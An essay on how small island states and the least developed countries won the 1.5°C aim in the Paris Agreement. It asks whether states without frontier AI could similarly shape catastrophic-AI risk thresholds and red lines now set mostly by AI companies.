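# Small island states, the 1.5°C limit and who draws the lines on catastrophic AI risk

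## What the 1.5°C limit is and what an AI risk line is

The 1.5°C limit is the stricter of two temperature aims in the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty that nearly all the world's governments adopted in December 2015. Small island states and the poorest countries, which had done very little to cause global warming but stood to suffer badly from it, pressed for 1.5°C. Most of the big polluters were ready to accept 2°C, but the lower number went into the treaty. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) puts many more states in a comparable position. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, but a catastrophe caused by such a model could reach countries that had no say in its development. In June 2026 a UN scientific panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious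 users", according to a timeline in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, an article from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC). The Paris episode raises the question of whether states without frontier AI could obtain a stricter limit on its dangers than its builders would choose.

### The wording of Article 2

The Paris Agreement operates under an older treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which governments adopted in New York on 9 May 1992. Nearly every state and the European Union are parties to the UNFCCC. The parties meet once a year in a Conference of the Parties (COP), and Paris hosted the twenty-first, COP21. They decide by consensus, which means a text passes if no party formally objects.

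Article 2 sets out the Paris Agreement's purpose, and paragraph 1(a) gives two temperature aims, both measured from pre-industrial levels. In the UNFCCC's official text, the first is "holding the increase in the global average temperature to well below 2 °C", and the second is "pursuing efforts to limit the temperature increase to 1.5 °C". The parties include the second aim because it "would significantly reduce the risks and impacts of climate change".

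"Holding" is the stronger verb because it describes a result, while "pursuing efforts" describes an attempt, which a government can make in good faith and still fail. The Agreement does not define "well below", so it sets no figure between 1.5°C and 2°C. Article 4 refers to "the long-term temperature goal" in the singular, which suggests a single goal that includes a harder aim, not two goals from which each party may choose. To meet this goal, Article 4 calls for global emissions to peak as soon as possible and, in the second half of this century, for a balance between the greenhouse gases that people emit and those that forests and other sinks remove. The Agreement does not assign states fixed shares of the cuts. Each state writes its own national contribution and submits a new one every five years.

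The Agreement doesn't define "pre-industrial" either. Scientists usually use the average temperature from 1850 to 1900, the earliest period with thermometer readings from enough of the globe. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, does the same. Factories were already burning coal by then, so the true pre-industrial temperature was perhaps a tenth of a degree lower.

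The 1.5°C limit refers to long-term warming, so a single hot year does not breach it. Global temperature varies by a tenth of a degree or more from one year to the next, partly because of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The IPCC uses twenty-year averages to separate the trend from this variation. The World Meteorological Organization put 2024 at about 1.55°C above the 1850–1900 average, making it the first calendar year above 1.5°C, but this did not breach the limit as the Agreement's parties understand it. A twenty-year average centred on a given year is complete only ten years later, so dating the crossing promptly requires forecasts for the missing years.

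### The islands and the least developed countries

Island governments founded the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) in 1990 to negotiate as a bloc. Of its 39 members today, 37 belong to the UN and make up nearly a fifth of its membership. The other two, the Cook Islands and Niue, take part in UN agencies. Small island developing states, which make up most of the bloc, have less than 1% of the world's population and economic output and have produced less than 1% of its greenhouse gases. Not all AOSIS members are small, poor islands. Belize and Guyana are on the American mainland, Papua New Guinea is large, and Singapore is rich. Many reports from around the time of the Paris conference count 44 islands in AOSIS because they include five observers, which were dependent territories such as Guam and Puerto Rico.

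The least developed countries (LDCs) are the states the UN lists as the poorest, based on income, health and education, and vulnerability to shocks. There were 48 in 2015, most of them in Africa. They also negotiate as a group in climate talks, and some, including Haiti and Tuvalu, belong to the small island states' bloc as well. The major emitters on the other side of the talks were chiefly China, the United States, the European Union and India.

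### Four kinds of AI risk line

AI risk has no single measure comparable to global temperature, and the people who want to limit AI's dangers have proposed several kinds of limit. The term "AI risk line" covers any stated limit beyond which an AI system's capability, behaviour or risk is meant to trigger safeguards or a halt. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) offers a convenient starting point by separating three kinds according to what each one measures. The terminology is still unsettled, and a post with the same main title on the OECD's AI site cautions that the terms have no universally accepted definition.

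A computing-power threshold, which counts the arithmetic used to train a model, is the simplest to apply. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and its provider then has extra duties. A company can calculate this number before training begins. But Koessler and colleagues stress that computing power is a poor guide to danger, and they would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

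A capability threshold is defined by what the finished model can do. An obvious example is a model that gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026), the American company that makes the Claude models, has a less obvious one in its safety policy, for AI that speeds up AI research enough to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers thought this meant doubling the productivity of researchers, and others thought it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve. The two can differ, since a researcher who works twice as fast may still have to wait for experiments to run. In April 2026 the company revised the policy to make clear that it meant the rate at which capabilities improve.

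A risk threshold sets a maximum probability for a stated harm. Older industries have used such figures for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, or about one such failure in 114,000 years of continuous flight. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues offer an AI version with the numbers left blank, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They regard risk thresholds as the most principled of the three kinds of threshold but the hardest to apply, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable.

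The three researchers propose using these kinds of threshold together. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace the steps by which a model could lead to the harm, and from this work out the capability at which the risk would become too high. That capability becomes the threshold for everyday decisions. The first step is a value judgment, so engineering cannot settle it. Whoever makes that judgment has to weigh harms against benefits and decide how much to pay for safety. The researchers conclude that regulators are the most legitimate people to do this, but they do not consider which country's regulators should decide when the harm could cross borders.

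The fourth kind, the red line, is a prohibition. A company that crosses a capability threshold must usually add safeguards and may then continue, but nobody may cross a red line. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for governments to agree on such prohibitions, gives two sorts of example. Some concern what people do with AI, such as giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Others concern what the system itself can do, such as copying or significantly improving itself without explicit human authorisation. The categories overlap in practice. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a capability threshold for cyberattack skills above which it would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards, so the threshold is a red line until then.

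### Who draws the lines now

AI companies draw most of the AI risk lines themselves. Anthropic published the first such safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own. The frameworks are voluntary, as Anthropic itself says, and the companies can change them. The edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July 2026 was the ninth in under three years. Some of the changes were small clarifications, but others moved a line. In May 2026, for example, the company revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to fit the danger it had in mind more closely. The company also judges whether it has reached its own thresholds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that the February 2026 rewrite made the company more open because it now publishes safety roadmaps and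 risk reports, but notes that these still rest largely on self-reporting. It also warns that competitors might treat the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Governments have so far mostly encouraged this arrangement. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company could define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. In a parallel statement, 27 countries and the European Union committed to identifying thresholds of their own. According to CFG's think-tank paper *AI risk thresholds*, the companies' frameworks were due by the next summit. That summit took place in Paris in February 2025, and many of the companies have since published frameworks, but no common threshold has resulted. In September 2026, after a meeting at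 the White House, AI executives signed another accord, which Euronews described as an accord to "self-police" (*AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026).

The European Union is the main exception, since its line is law. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of models in the "systemic risk" class to test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. But the 10<sup>25</sup> figure only determines who has these duties, not how much risk is too much. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds that the AI Act, California's law SB 53 and the Seoul commitments all call for risk assessment but leave the method largely undefined. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to comply with the Act, calls for "state of the art" methods, but there is no consensus on what those are.

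The boldest demand comes from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign run by two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. Launched at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025, it urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. By the summer of 2026 more than 300 prominent people had signed, including 11 former heads of state and ministers and the climate scientist Jean Jouzel, a former vice-chair of the IPCC. The campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the wording to scientists and diplomats. Its practical plan for 2026 was a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers, either of which would only open the way to negotiations. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that, five weeks before the deadline, UN Secretary-General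 António Guterres was still asking states for safeguards within another year. The campaign's organisers cite as precedents arms-control treaties, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the ban on landmines, which smaller powers and civil society achieved without the largest military states, but they do not mention the 1.5°C limit.

Some states without frontier AI have begun to ask for a part in this. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the President of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement posted on the Finnish president's website. They want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The statement does not specify who would choose those thresholds. The first signatories included Kenya, South Africa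 and Moldova. Singapore was the only AOSIS member among them, and none was an LDC. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States and China were absent.

The value of the Paris precedent to such states is open to dispute. One view is that vulnerable states moved the temperature limit by their own efforts and that states without frontier AI could do the same on AI. A second is that the major emitters conceded a number and little else, so a similar success on AI might change very little. A third is that AI is too concentrated, developing too fast and too contested for the comparison to hold. The climate half of each view draws on published accounts of the negotiations, while the AI half applies published arguments to a new case. The disagreement depends on whether consensus rules help or block vulnerable states, whether states without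 frontier AI share the islands' unity and moral claim, and whether anyone can define an AI risk line as precisely as a temperature limit.

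## How the 1.5°C limit got into the Paris Agreement

### The 2°C goal and the first call for 1.5°C

The UNFCCC's objective is to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but the treaty has no figure for how much warming is dangerous. Researchers and politicians settled on 2°C. According to The Narwhal's *Global Leaders Fight for New 1.5 Degrees Warming Target*, the figure has circulated widely since the Stockholm Environment Institute published a study of dangerous climate change in 1990. The European Union adopted it in 1996, after its ministers had considered the IPCC's second assessment of climate science, according to Bill Hare's *Turning up the heat* (Climate Analytics, 2015). Hare is a climate scientist who advised the government of St Lucia in Paris, so his account comes from the islands' side.

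Small island states first asked for emissions cuts rather than a temperature limit. In 1994 AOSIS proposed a draft protocol, written by Nauru, that would have required industrialised countries to cut their carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2005. *Leading from the Frontline* (Morgan, Carter and Manoa, 2024), a history of Pacific climate diplomacy, dates the change of approach to 2008. To decide whether to push for more than the big blocs were offering, AOSIS commissioned the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research to study what 2°C of warming would do to small islands. The researchers found that the consequences would be devastating. In December 2008, at COP14 in Poznań, Poland, AOSIS called for a limit of 1.5°C. Tuvalu decided to support a stricter limit, "well below" 1.5°C, according to Webster's *A brief history of the 1.5C target*.

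Even 1.5°C was a compromise for these countries. James Fletcher, St Lucia's environment minister in 2015, and Hare, his scientific adviser, wrote *Why 1.5C matters* almost a decade after Paris. They call the limit a threshold for survival and say that it was never free of harm. They add that vulnerable countries were already suffering severe effects at just over 1°C of warming.

### From Copenhagen to the Paris drafts

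"1.5 to stay alive" became the islands' slogan in 2009, the year of the Copenhagen summit. Before the summit, Tuvalu and AOSIS both proposed legal texts for a "Copenhagen Protocol" that would aim for 1.5°C and require global emissions to fall to 85% below 1990 levels by 2050. Australia, the largest member of the Pacific Islands Forum, preferred 2°C. In August its prime minister, Kevin Rudd, persuaded the Forum's island leaders to sign a statement that endorsed 2°C, but they still took the AOSIS position to Copenhagen. Tuvalu's prime minister, Apisai Ielemia, complained there that Rudd was lobbying Pacific governments to weaken that position.

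The islands failed to win over either the industrialised countries or the largest developing ones. An emotional appeal by Tuvalu's negotiator held up the talks, and some blamed Tuvalu for splitting the developing countries, because China and India did not support 1.5°C. Webster repeats one account of the final hours in which Chinese delegates argued for removing the figure from the text. Mohamed Nasheed, the president of the Maldives, reportedly replied, "How can you ask my country to go extinct?"

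The result was the Copenhagen Accord, a short political agreement with a goal of keeping warming below 2°C and a promise to consider 1.5°C later. After a procedural fight, the conference only "took note" of it. More than 140 countries still declared their support during 2010, according to *Summary report, 29 November* (2015), a record of the Paris talks by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental negotiations.

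At COP16 in Cancún, Mexico, in December 2010, the parties made 2°C a formal goal of the UN talks and agreed to review between 2013 and 2015 whether it was strict enough. The review helped the islands by putting the question of 1.5°C on the official schedule, and the experts who conducted it concluded in 2015 that 2°C was inadequate. A year after Cancún, in Durban, South Africa, governments agreed to negotiate a new agreement by the end of 2015 that would cover all countries. Hare recalls in his article for Climate Analytics that small island states and LDCs inserted 1.5°C into the draft texts from then on.

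At Warsaw in 2013, governments also decided to let each country determine its own contribution to limiting warming. By the opening of the Paris conference, 186 of the 196 parties had submitted plans, and independent researchers calculated that these plans, if fully carried out, would lead to about 2.7°C of warming by 2100. These figures come from *Conference Diplomacy* (Brun, 2016), by Aslak Brun, who was Norway's chief climate negotiator. Most governments had therefore written their plans before they arrived in Paris to argue over a common temperature limit, and the plans did not meet even the looser limit of 2°C.

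The Pacific islands' long-running dispute with Australia continued in 2015. Island leaders met without Australia in Suva, Fiji, in early September and called for the new agreement to limit warming to 1.5°C. The following week, at the Pacific Islands Forum in Port Moresby, Australia's prime minister, Tony Abbott, refused to back that limit, and the Forum left it out of its declaration. Anote Tong, the president of Kiribati, suggested that Australia should leave the Forum if it could not support the islands in the global talks.

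### A coalition forms in private

Meanwhile, a smaller group of ministers was meeting outside the formal negotiations. It became known in Paris as the High Ambition Coalition, and its members disagree about who created it.

Brun traces the meetings of ministers from ambitious countries to the Durban conference of 2011. Connie Hedegaard, then the EU's climate commissioner, wanted to bring these ministers together, and Norway's environment minister, Erik Solheim, liked the idea. The meetings took place about twice a year, and the European Commission and Norway usually paid for and chaired them. In May 2015 they invited the Marshall Islands to co-chair one in Berlin, because Mary Robinson, the UN's climate envoy and a former president of Ireland, had advised them to include a developing country in the leadership. Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, then took over as convener.

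Morgan and colleagues present the coalition as de Brum's strategy. They say that during 2015 he gathered a core group of foreign ministers from rich and poor countries to work out shared positions, and that the group met in secret and wrote sensitive messages by hand. The Wilson Center's *Small Island States and the Paris Agreement*, an essay by the law professor Maxine Burkett, also credits de Brum with the idea. But the EU's next climate commissioner, Miguel Arias Cañete, called the coalition a "masterplan of Europe and its allies".

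Brun and Cañete each gave their own side a large role, and historians of island diplomacy look first at the islands. Brun's version is the most detailed, with dates and a list of who came to Berlin, and he calls de Brum's leadership masterful. The European and island versions can largely be reconciled if the Europeans built the group and de Brum later gave it a public face and a much larger following.

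About a dozen parties attended the Berlin meeting, including Angola, Gambia, Grenada, Mexico, Peru, St Lucia and Switzerland. The European Union was the only major emitter represented. The ministers met again in Paris in July, New York in September and Paris in November. Between meetings, their negotiators worked on wording for the most disputed points so that they could support one another in the official talks before other delegations knew they had agreed on anything.

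### The first week in Paris

More than 150 heads of state and government attended the opening on Monday, 30 November 2015. AOSIS had published its demands the day before. Its chair, Thoriq Ibrahim of the Maldives, asked for a goal of "well below 1.5 degrees", which was stricter than the slogan's 1.5°C. That Monday, the Climate Vulnerable Forum, a separate group that includes bigger countries such as Bangladesh and the Philippines, issued a declaration for 1.5°C and called for the world economy to decarbonise fully by 2050. BusinessGreen's *Paris climate talks*, a reprint of a Guardian report, described this as a break with the G77, the bloc that traditionally represents most developing countries.

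Some of these governments made clear that they would not give up the 1.5°C limit. Bangladesh's environment minister, Anwar Hossain Manju, said his country refused "to be the sacrifice of the international community in Paris". His counterpart from Barbados, Denis Lowe, said that leaving out 1.5°C, or including it only as a token, would amount to rejecting his people's right to exist.

Saleemul Huq, who spoke for the Climate Vulnerable Forum, was less hopeful. He told reporters that 106 of the 195 countries wanted 1.5°C, but that the talks were "a power game" and the powerful opposed it. He accepted that the demand was not realistic in Paris but said it was still the right thing to do.

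Huq's figure of 106 became the usual one in the press. Hare wrote for Climate Analytics that some 114 governments supported the limit by halfway through the summit. Both men were advocates, and neither named the countries. The total was plausible but nearly the same as six years earlier, since Morgan and colleagues count more than 100 supporters by the end of the Copenhagen summit. AOSIS and the LDCs together had fewer than 90 members, even counting countries in both groups twice, so both figures must include many others, among them Venezuela and Bolivia.

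The French hosts were open to the 1.5°C limit from the first day. President François Hollande told leaders that success required a credible path to keep warming below 2°C, "or 1.5°C if possible". Laurent Fabius, the foreign minister, who presided over the conference, used similar wording. Hare thought the French had been paying attention and knew they could not get an agreement without giving the lower figure some meaningful place in it.

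Negotiators spent the first week on the draft. In UN texts, square brackets mark wording that the parties have not agreed, and Article 2, on the agreement's purpose, was full of them. The UNFCCC's *Task Sheet on Article 2* (2015) listed six versions of the temperature limit: "below 1.5 °C", "below 2 °C", "well below 2 °C", "as far below 2 °C as possible", and two that paired the figures, one with 1.5°C first and one with 2°C first. A seventh option, which the United States preferred, was to leave the article out. On 4 December, US delegates repeated that the agreement's purpose belonged in the separate parts of the text, a change that would have removed the paragraph containing all the temperature figures.

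Saudi Arabia, which also spoke for the Arab Group, objected more directly, at several points in the text. The Arab Group opposed St Lucia's proposal that the UNFCCC secretariat take 1.5°C into account when it next added up the national plans. When the parties discussed asking the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C, Saudi Arabia and others questioned what it would add to the panel's regular assessments. Tuvalu answered that newer research might have appeared since the last assessment. On 5 December the Saudi delegate said that any goal for governments' efforts "needs to be substantiated by proven science". Brun writes that some oil-producing developing countries resisted a stricter temperature goal because they thought it would hurt their main export industry.

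By Saturday, 5 December, the negotiators had reduced the six versions to two. The UNFCCC's *Draft climate agreement adopted by 195 countries* (2015), as excerpted that day on a human-rights website, listed them as "below 1.5 °C" and "well below 2 °C", with a bracketed "or" between them. Despite the title, governments had adopted the draft only as a basis for further talks. They had not yet agreed to 1.5°C, but they had dropped the weakest wording, a plain "below 2 °C", for the moment.

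### The second week

On the Saturday evening, ministers took over the work. Fabius set up the Comité de Paris, a body open to all the parties, which he chaired, and asked about a dozen ministers to lead smaller consultations on the hardest issues. They usually worked in pairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. He chose Tine Sundtoft of Norway and James Fletcher of St Lucia to lead the consultations on the long-term goal.

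The Earth Negotiations Bulletin names a different pair for this subject, Pa Ousman of The Gambia and Amber Rudd of the United Kingdom. This is probably a mistake, because the bulletin mentions four consultations but lists only three, and seems to have merged two of them. Brun, who worked with Fletcher, names Sundtoft and Fletcher. So does *Positive trends emerging on ambition and long term goals* (2015), a notice from the conference published by SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment agency.

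St Lucia was an active member of AOSIS. Fletcher in effect led the Caribbean negotiating group and was uniting its delegations around "1.5 to stay alive", but as a facilitator he had to be dispassionate about the same demand. The summary of Fletcher (2021), in *The Battle for Small Island Developing States*, describes this as switching between hats. Norway and St Lucia had both attended the coalition's Berlin meeting, and Brun notes in a footnote that the French chose ministers from the coalition's core group as facilitators. Saudi Arabia and other opponents of 1.5°C were therefore negotiating under two ministers who had spent the year preparing for an ambitious result.

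The facilitators' reports show opposition shrinking but not disappearing. On 7 December, several developed and developing countries were willing to mention 1.5°C, while others supported the limit agreed at Cancún. The next day, Sundtoft and Fletcher reported that "a significant number" of countries were willing to explore such language, but some parties had not changed their position. On 9 December, they reported that most would accept 1.5°C in the article on the agreement's purpose if the text also dealt with sustainable development, fairness, food security and support for poorer countries.

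Much of this took place at night and behind closed doors. Sundtoft and Fletcher first sought agreement among a few of the most interested parties, then took the result to the full group. At one point they had to tell Fabius that a text everyone could accept at that moment would have to leave out the high-ambition option. He strongly advised them to keep it. France then lobbied the strongest opponents, including three members of the G20 group of large economies, and persuaded them. This is Brun's account, and he doesn't name the three or say what France offered them. He worked closely with the French team and admired it, so he may give its diplomacy too much credit. But he also admits that Norway and St Lucia had "limited leverage", and this unflattering detail makes his account easier to believe. Fletcher and Hare also recall strong support from the French.

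The French had also invited national leaders to the beginning of the conference. In Copenhagen, leaders had arrived near the end and complicated the final bargaining. French officials had held preparatory meetings at which ministers broke into small groups to answer questions they had not seen in advance. *Half Time at the Paris COP21*, written mid-summit by the French think tank IDDRI, called the handover from officials to ministers transparent and consensual. The Fridtjof Nansen Institute (2026) attributes the near-universal support for the agreement to the presidency's decision to hear every delegation and build the text from the ground up. In Brun's account, however, the French kept an option on the table that the facilitators could not yet get everyone to accept.

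Todd Stern, the American climate envoy, gave the coalition its name at a working dinner in Paris on 6 December, the first full meeting that the United States attended. De Brum revealed the coalition to the press around the middle of the talks, and the African, Caribbean and Pacific group of states brought its membership to almost 100. According to Brun, the United States publicly appeared with the coalition two days before the conference ended, and Brazil followed a day later. There was no official list of members. Brun says only that more than a hundred countries supported the coalition's messages, which does not necessarily mean they were members. Australia asked to join, and de Brum replied that he looked forward to hearing what more it might do.

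Brazil mattered because it negotiated alongside China, India and South Africa. Morgan and colleagues write that de Brum settled the wording of the temperature goal with Brazil to win its support, which helped ensure that China and India would not block the agreement. They cite a Brazilian blog post from the day of adoption for the claim about the wording, which is thin evidence.

### From three options to one sentence

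Fabius published his first draft of the whole agreement at three in the afternoon on Wednesday, 9 December. Article 2 in this version of the UNFCCC's *Draft Paris Outcome* (2015) gave three options for the limit on warming:

- "below 2 °C";
- "well below 2°C", with an optional addition, that countries would "scale up global efforts to limit temperature increase to below 1.5 °C";
- "below 1.5°C".

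Elektor's *Draft Agreement*, a close reading of the text, describes the return of the plain 2°C option as a surprise, because negotiators had cut it four days earlier. This widened the range again and made the middle option look more like a compromise. It is not known whether the French intended that. AOSIS, the Caribbean states and many others responded that a goal below 1.5°C was critical.

Whichever option the parties chose for the limit, the draft also required them to take account of science, equity, sustainable development, food security and "the availability of means of implementation", which in these talks means money, technology and training for poorer countries. The middle option also had a bracketed clause acknowledging that some regions and ecosystems would face high risks from warming above 1.5°C.

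The second version, released at 9 p.m. on Thursday, 10 December, reduced the three options to one. Governments were to hold warming "well below 2 °C" and "to pursue efforts to limit the temperature increase to 1.5 °C". This was a softer form of the middle option. It dropped the promise to scale up global efforts and the word "below" before 1.5°C, and it replaced the clause about high risks with a statement that the lower limit would "significantly reduce risks and impacts". In exchange, 1.5°C now appeared without brackets and without the list of conditions after it. What remained of those conditions moved elsewhere in Article 2, partly to an opening phrase about sustainable development and efforts to eradicate poverty.

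Ajit's *Debate behind closed doors on the temperature goal in Paris Agreement* compares the successive drafts, and also shows how the provisions for reaching the limit changed. The 9 December draft still gave parties a choice between cutting global emissions by 40–70% and by 70–95% below 2010 levels by 2050. The next day's draft replaced both ranges with "greenhouse gas emissions neutrality" in the second half of the century. The adopted text refers instead to a balance between emissions and removals. Hare recalls that many delegates would have given up the temperature goal to get the word "decarbonisation" into the agreement. Oil exporters deeply opposed that word and, he says, nearly any term with "carbon" in it.

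Although the draft was clean, a few parties still opposed 1.5°C at a meeting that Fabius chaired through the night of 10 December, while many others insisted on it. Bilateral meetings continued throughout Friday. The last obstacle for the rich countries was a separate part of the agreement, on losses caused by climate change. Brun reports that the United States and other OECD members accepted 1.5°C as an "aspirational goal" in return for an explicit statement that the provisions on loss and damage created no liability.

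On Saturday, 12 December, Fabius told the delegates that the final draft included 1.5°C, and the room applauded, according to Elektor's *Draft Paris Agreement* (2015). The sentence on 1.5°C was almost word for word the one from Thursday night. At about half past seven that evening, Fabius asked whether there were objections, heard none and declared the agreement adopted. Nicaragua then complained that he had not let it speak beforehand.

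Thursday's version of the UNFCCC's *Draft Paris Outcome* (2015) also invited the IPCC to write a "technical paper" on 1.5°C by 2018. The final decision changed this to a special report, despite Saudi doubts in the first week.

The islands' negotiators and their partners describe the result differently. Fletcher and Hare write that big emitters tried to reduce 1.5°C to a non-binding aspiration and that AOSIS and the LDCs defeated them, making it an "operational, legally binding directive". Brun, who was also at the talks, says the rich countries agreed to an aspiration. *1.5 To Stay Alive?* (Benjamin and Thomas 2019), which is sympathetic to the islands and traces the outcome mainly to the expert review, also calls the goal aspirational. Fletcher and Hare have a point, since the treaty is legally binding and includes 1.5°C, but Brun's description is closer to Article 2, which calls only for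 efforts. Brun overstates the result, though, when he says that the outcome on long-term ambition was very close to what the coalition had asked for. An internal message of 9 December listed the coalition's demands, including "firm recognition" of a goal below 1.5°C and deep cuts in emissions by mid-century. The agreement has no date or figure for such cuts.

It was still more than many governments and well-placed observers had expected, Hare writes, and negotiators from some big countries had been shocked to find the matter under discussion at all. He found their shock hard to believe, since the figure had been in the drafts for four years. Brun's own predictions, made for a forecasting study before the conference, also turned out too low.

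### Where the major emitters began and ended

Most of the evidence on the emitters' positions comes from Ajit, who wrote for the Third World Network, a campaigning organisation based in Malaysia. Observers could not attend the closed sessions, so the network asked several negotiators what had been said. Ajit doesn't name them, and the words he attributes to governments are second-hand. He first lists the European Union among the parties that favoured 2°C, but later describes it as supporting 1.5°C. The EU may have changed its position during the talks, or his sources may have remembered it differently.

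The early positions of the United States, China, India and Brazil in the table come from his report, except for the American preference for dropping the article, which comes from the public record. The table includes Brazil and Saudi Arabia alongside the four main emitters because both played a large part in the dispute.

| Party | Early position | Position at the end |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Below 2°C; called 1.5°C "very ambitious" and preferred to have no article on purpose | Joined the High Ambition Coalition; accepted 1.5°C as an aspiration |
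| European Union | Reported as favouring 2°C and also as supporting 1.5°C; wanted a target for 2050 | Backed both figures as an early member of the coalition |
| China | Below 2°C, with 1.5°C as a possible vision, tied to equity and poverty reduction | Stayed outside the coalition; accepted both figures |
| India | Any figure, if the text explained how to reach it and divided the remaining emissions fairly | Stayed outside the coalition; accepted both figures without the division it wanted |
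| Brazil | No objection to 1.5°C as a direction of travel | Joined the coalition near the end |
| Saudi Arabia | Opposed 1.5°C, citing weak evidence and the lack of support for poorer countries | Accepted the text and, for the Arab Group, congratulated the world on it |

The positions were closer than the public argument suggested. One developing-country negotiator told Ajit's organisation that a formula with both numbers seemed widely acceptable, and the four chief emitters were willing to work on one. According to the same report, the American delegates warned that "the more ambitious we go, the more difficult it is to get there". China's negotiators said that 1.5°C would require some countries to remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emitted, which would be hard even with carbon capture and storage. India argued over how to divide the remaining emissions among countries, and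 said it could accept either number if that was settled.

Brun remembers more resistance than this, with "strong opposition" from both developed and developing countries. The two accounts may describe different days, since delegates can resist a figure in one session and help draft it in the next. Saudi Arabia is the only government that Hare, Ajit and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin all name as an objector. It is also a member of the G20, so it is an obvious candidate for one of the three opponents that France won over, but naming the other two would be guesswork.

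## The view that vulnerable states moved the limit and could do so for AI

Supporters of this view believe the islands and the LDCs put 1.5°C into the Paris Agreement, and that other states with little power can learn from how they did it. Bolon (2018), in *1.5 to Stay Alive*, attributes the limit largely to AOSIS lobbying and finds the victory more impressive because some of the world's most powerful countries opposed it. Tufts Hemispheres' *AOSIS and the Politics of Climate Survival* (2026) argues more broadly that small states united around clear goals "can reshape the parameters of global governance", and suggests that coastal and delta countries in South Asia, West Africa and Latin America form similar blocs.

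The argument for AI is that most states will never build a frontier model, but they have votes, they can recruit experts, and a catastrophe would harm their people too. If they agreed on a stricter AI risk line and kept asking for it, the countries that build frontier AI might eventually find it easier to accept the line than to keep refusing.

### Whether Paris would have named only 2°C

The view assumes that without AOSIS and the LDCs, Article 2 would have mentioned only 2°C. The history supports this fairly well, though nobody can test it directly. When AOSIS called for 1.5°C in 2008, the big blocs were offering nothing stricter than 2°C, and governments later wrote 2°C into the Copenhagen and Cancún texts.

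Ourbak and Magnan (2017), in *The Paris Agreement and climate change negotiations*, credit AOSIS with keeping the question open. They write that it started the expert dialogue whose final report discussed 1.5°C, and that it won support for that figure from African and Asian countries and the LDC group. By their account, the islands and their partners got 1.5°C into Article 2 "despite strong reluctance from major emitters". Timothée Ourbak conducted the French presidency's dialogue with low-lying countries, so he saw some of this recruiting himself, but the job also gave him reason to think well of the islands.

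Brun, a Norwegian with no need to flatter AOSIS, also supports the claim. He recalls that in the second week, a text everyone could accept would still have left out the high-ambition option. If he is right, the easiest agreement to reach was one without 1.5°C.

The islands' failure at Copenhagen in 2009 is harder to explain on this view. They made the same demand there, with the same slogan and the support of more than 100 countries, so numbers and moral pressure were evidently not enough. By 2015 the expert review, the European-led ministers' meetings and the French presidency were also helping them. Supporters of the view can reply that AOSIS members helped to secure the review and that Tony de Brum turned the ministers' meetings into a much larger coalition, but the islands didn't choose who would preside over the conference.

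The emitters may also have resisted less than the islands remember. Ajit's informants said that the four chief emitters were willing to work on a formula with both numbers. But without seven years of pressure from the islands, there would probably have been no second number to include. Scientists probably wouldn't have forced governments to consider 1.5°C on their own either, since the IPCC wrote its special report on 1.5°C only after the Paris conference asked for it. The islands and the LDCs were therefore probably necessary to the result, but they couldn't have produced it alone.

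### Borrowed power

AOSIS has interested political scientists since the 1990s because its record is hard to reconcile with the idea that powerful states get what they want. In *Borrowing power to influence international negotiations*, Carola Betzold (2010) studied the climate talks from 1990 to 1997 and found that AOSIS shaped them far more than its members' resources would predict. Building on work by the negotiation scholars Jeffrey Rubin and William Zartman, she argues that a weak party can do this by borrowing power from outside itself. *Against all odds*, a master's thesis by Floriánová (2019), draws on interviews with two people who worked for AOSIS in the talks. It uses the same framework and divides the borrowing into four kinds.

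A weak party can gain influence in negotiations, mainly by forming a coalition and acting early. Many island delegations once consisted of one or two people, who could not follow several meetings at once. A group of 39 countries can share the work and propose a text before anyone else has written one. Some negotiators worked through more than one group. Ian Fry, Tuvalu's ambassador, also represented the LDC group in Paris, so two blocs could voice Tuvalu's position.

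A weak party can also gain influence by appealing to principles that other governments already claim to accept. Few governments would openly defend letting a country disappear because of pollution it didn't cause. The Maldives made use of this a few weeks before the Copenhagen summit, when its cabinet met underwater. Pictures of the meeting spread around the world and cost very little compared with a normal diplomatic campaign.

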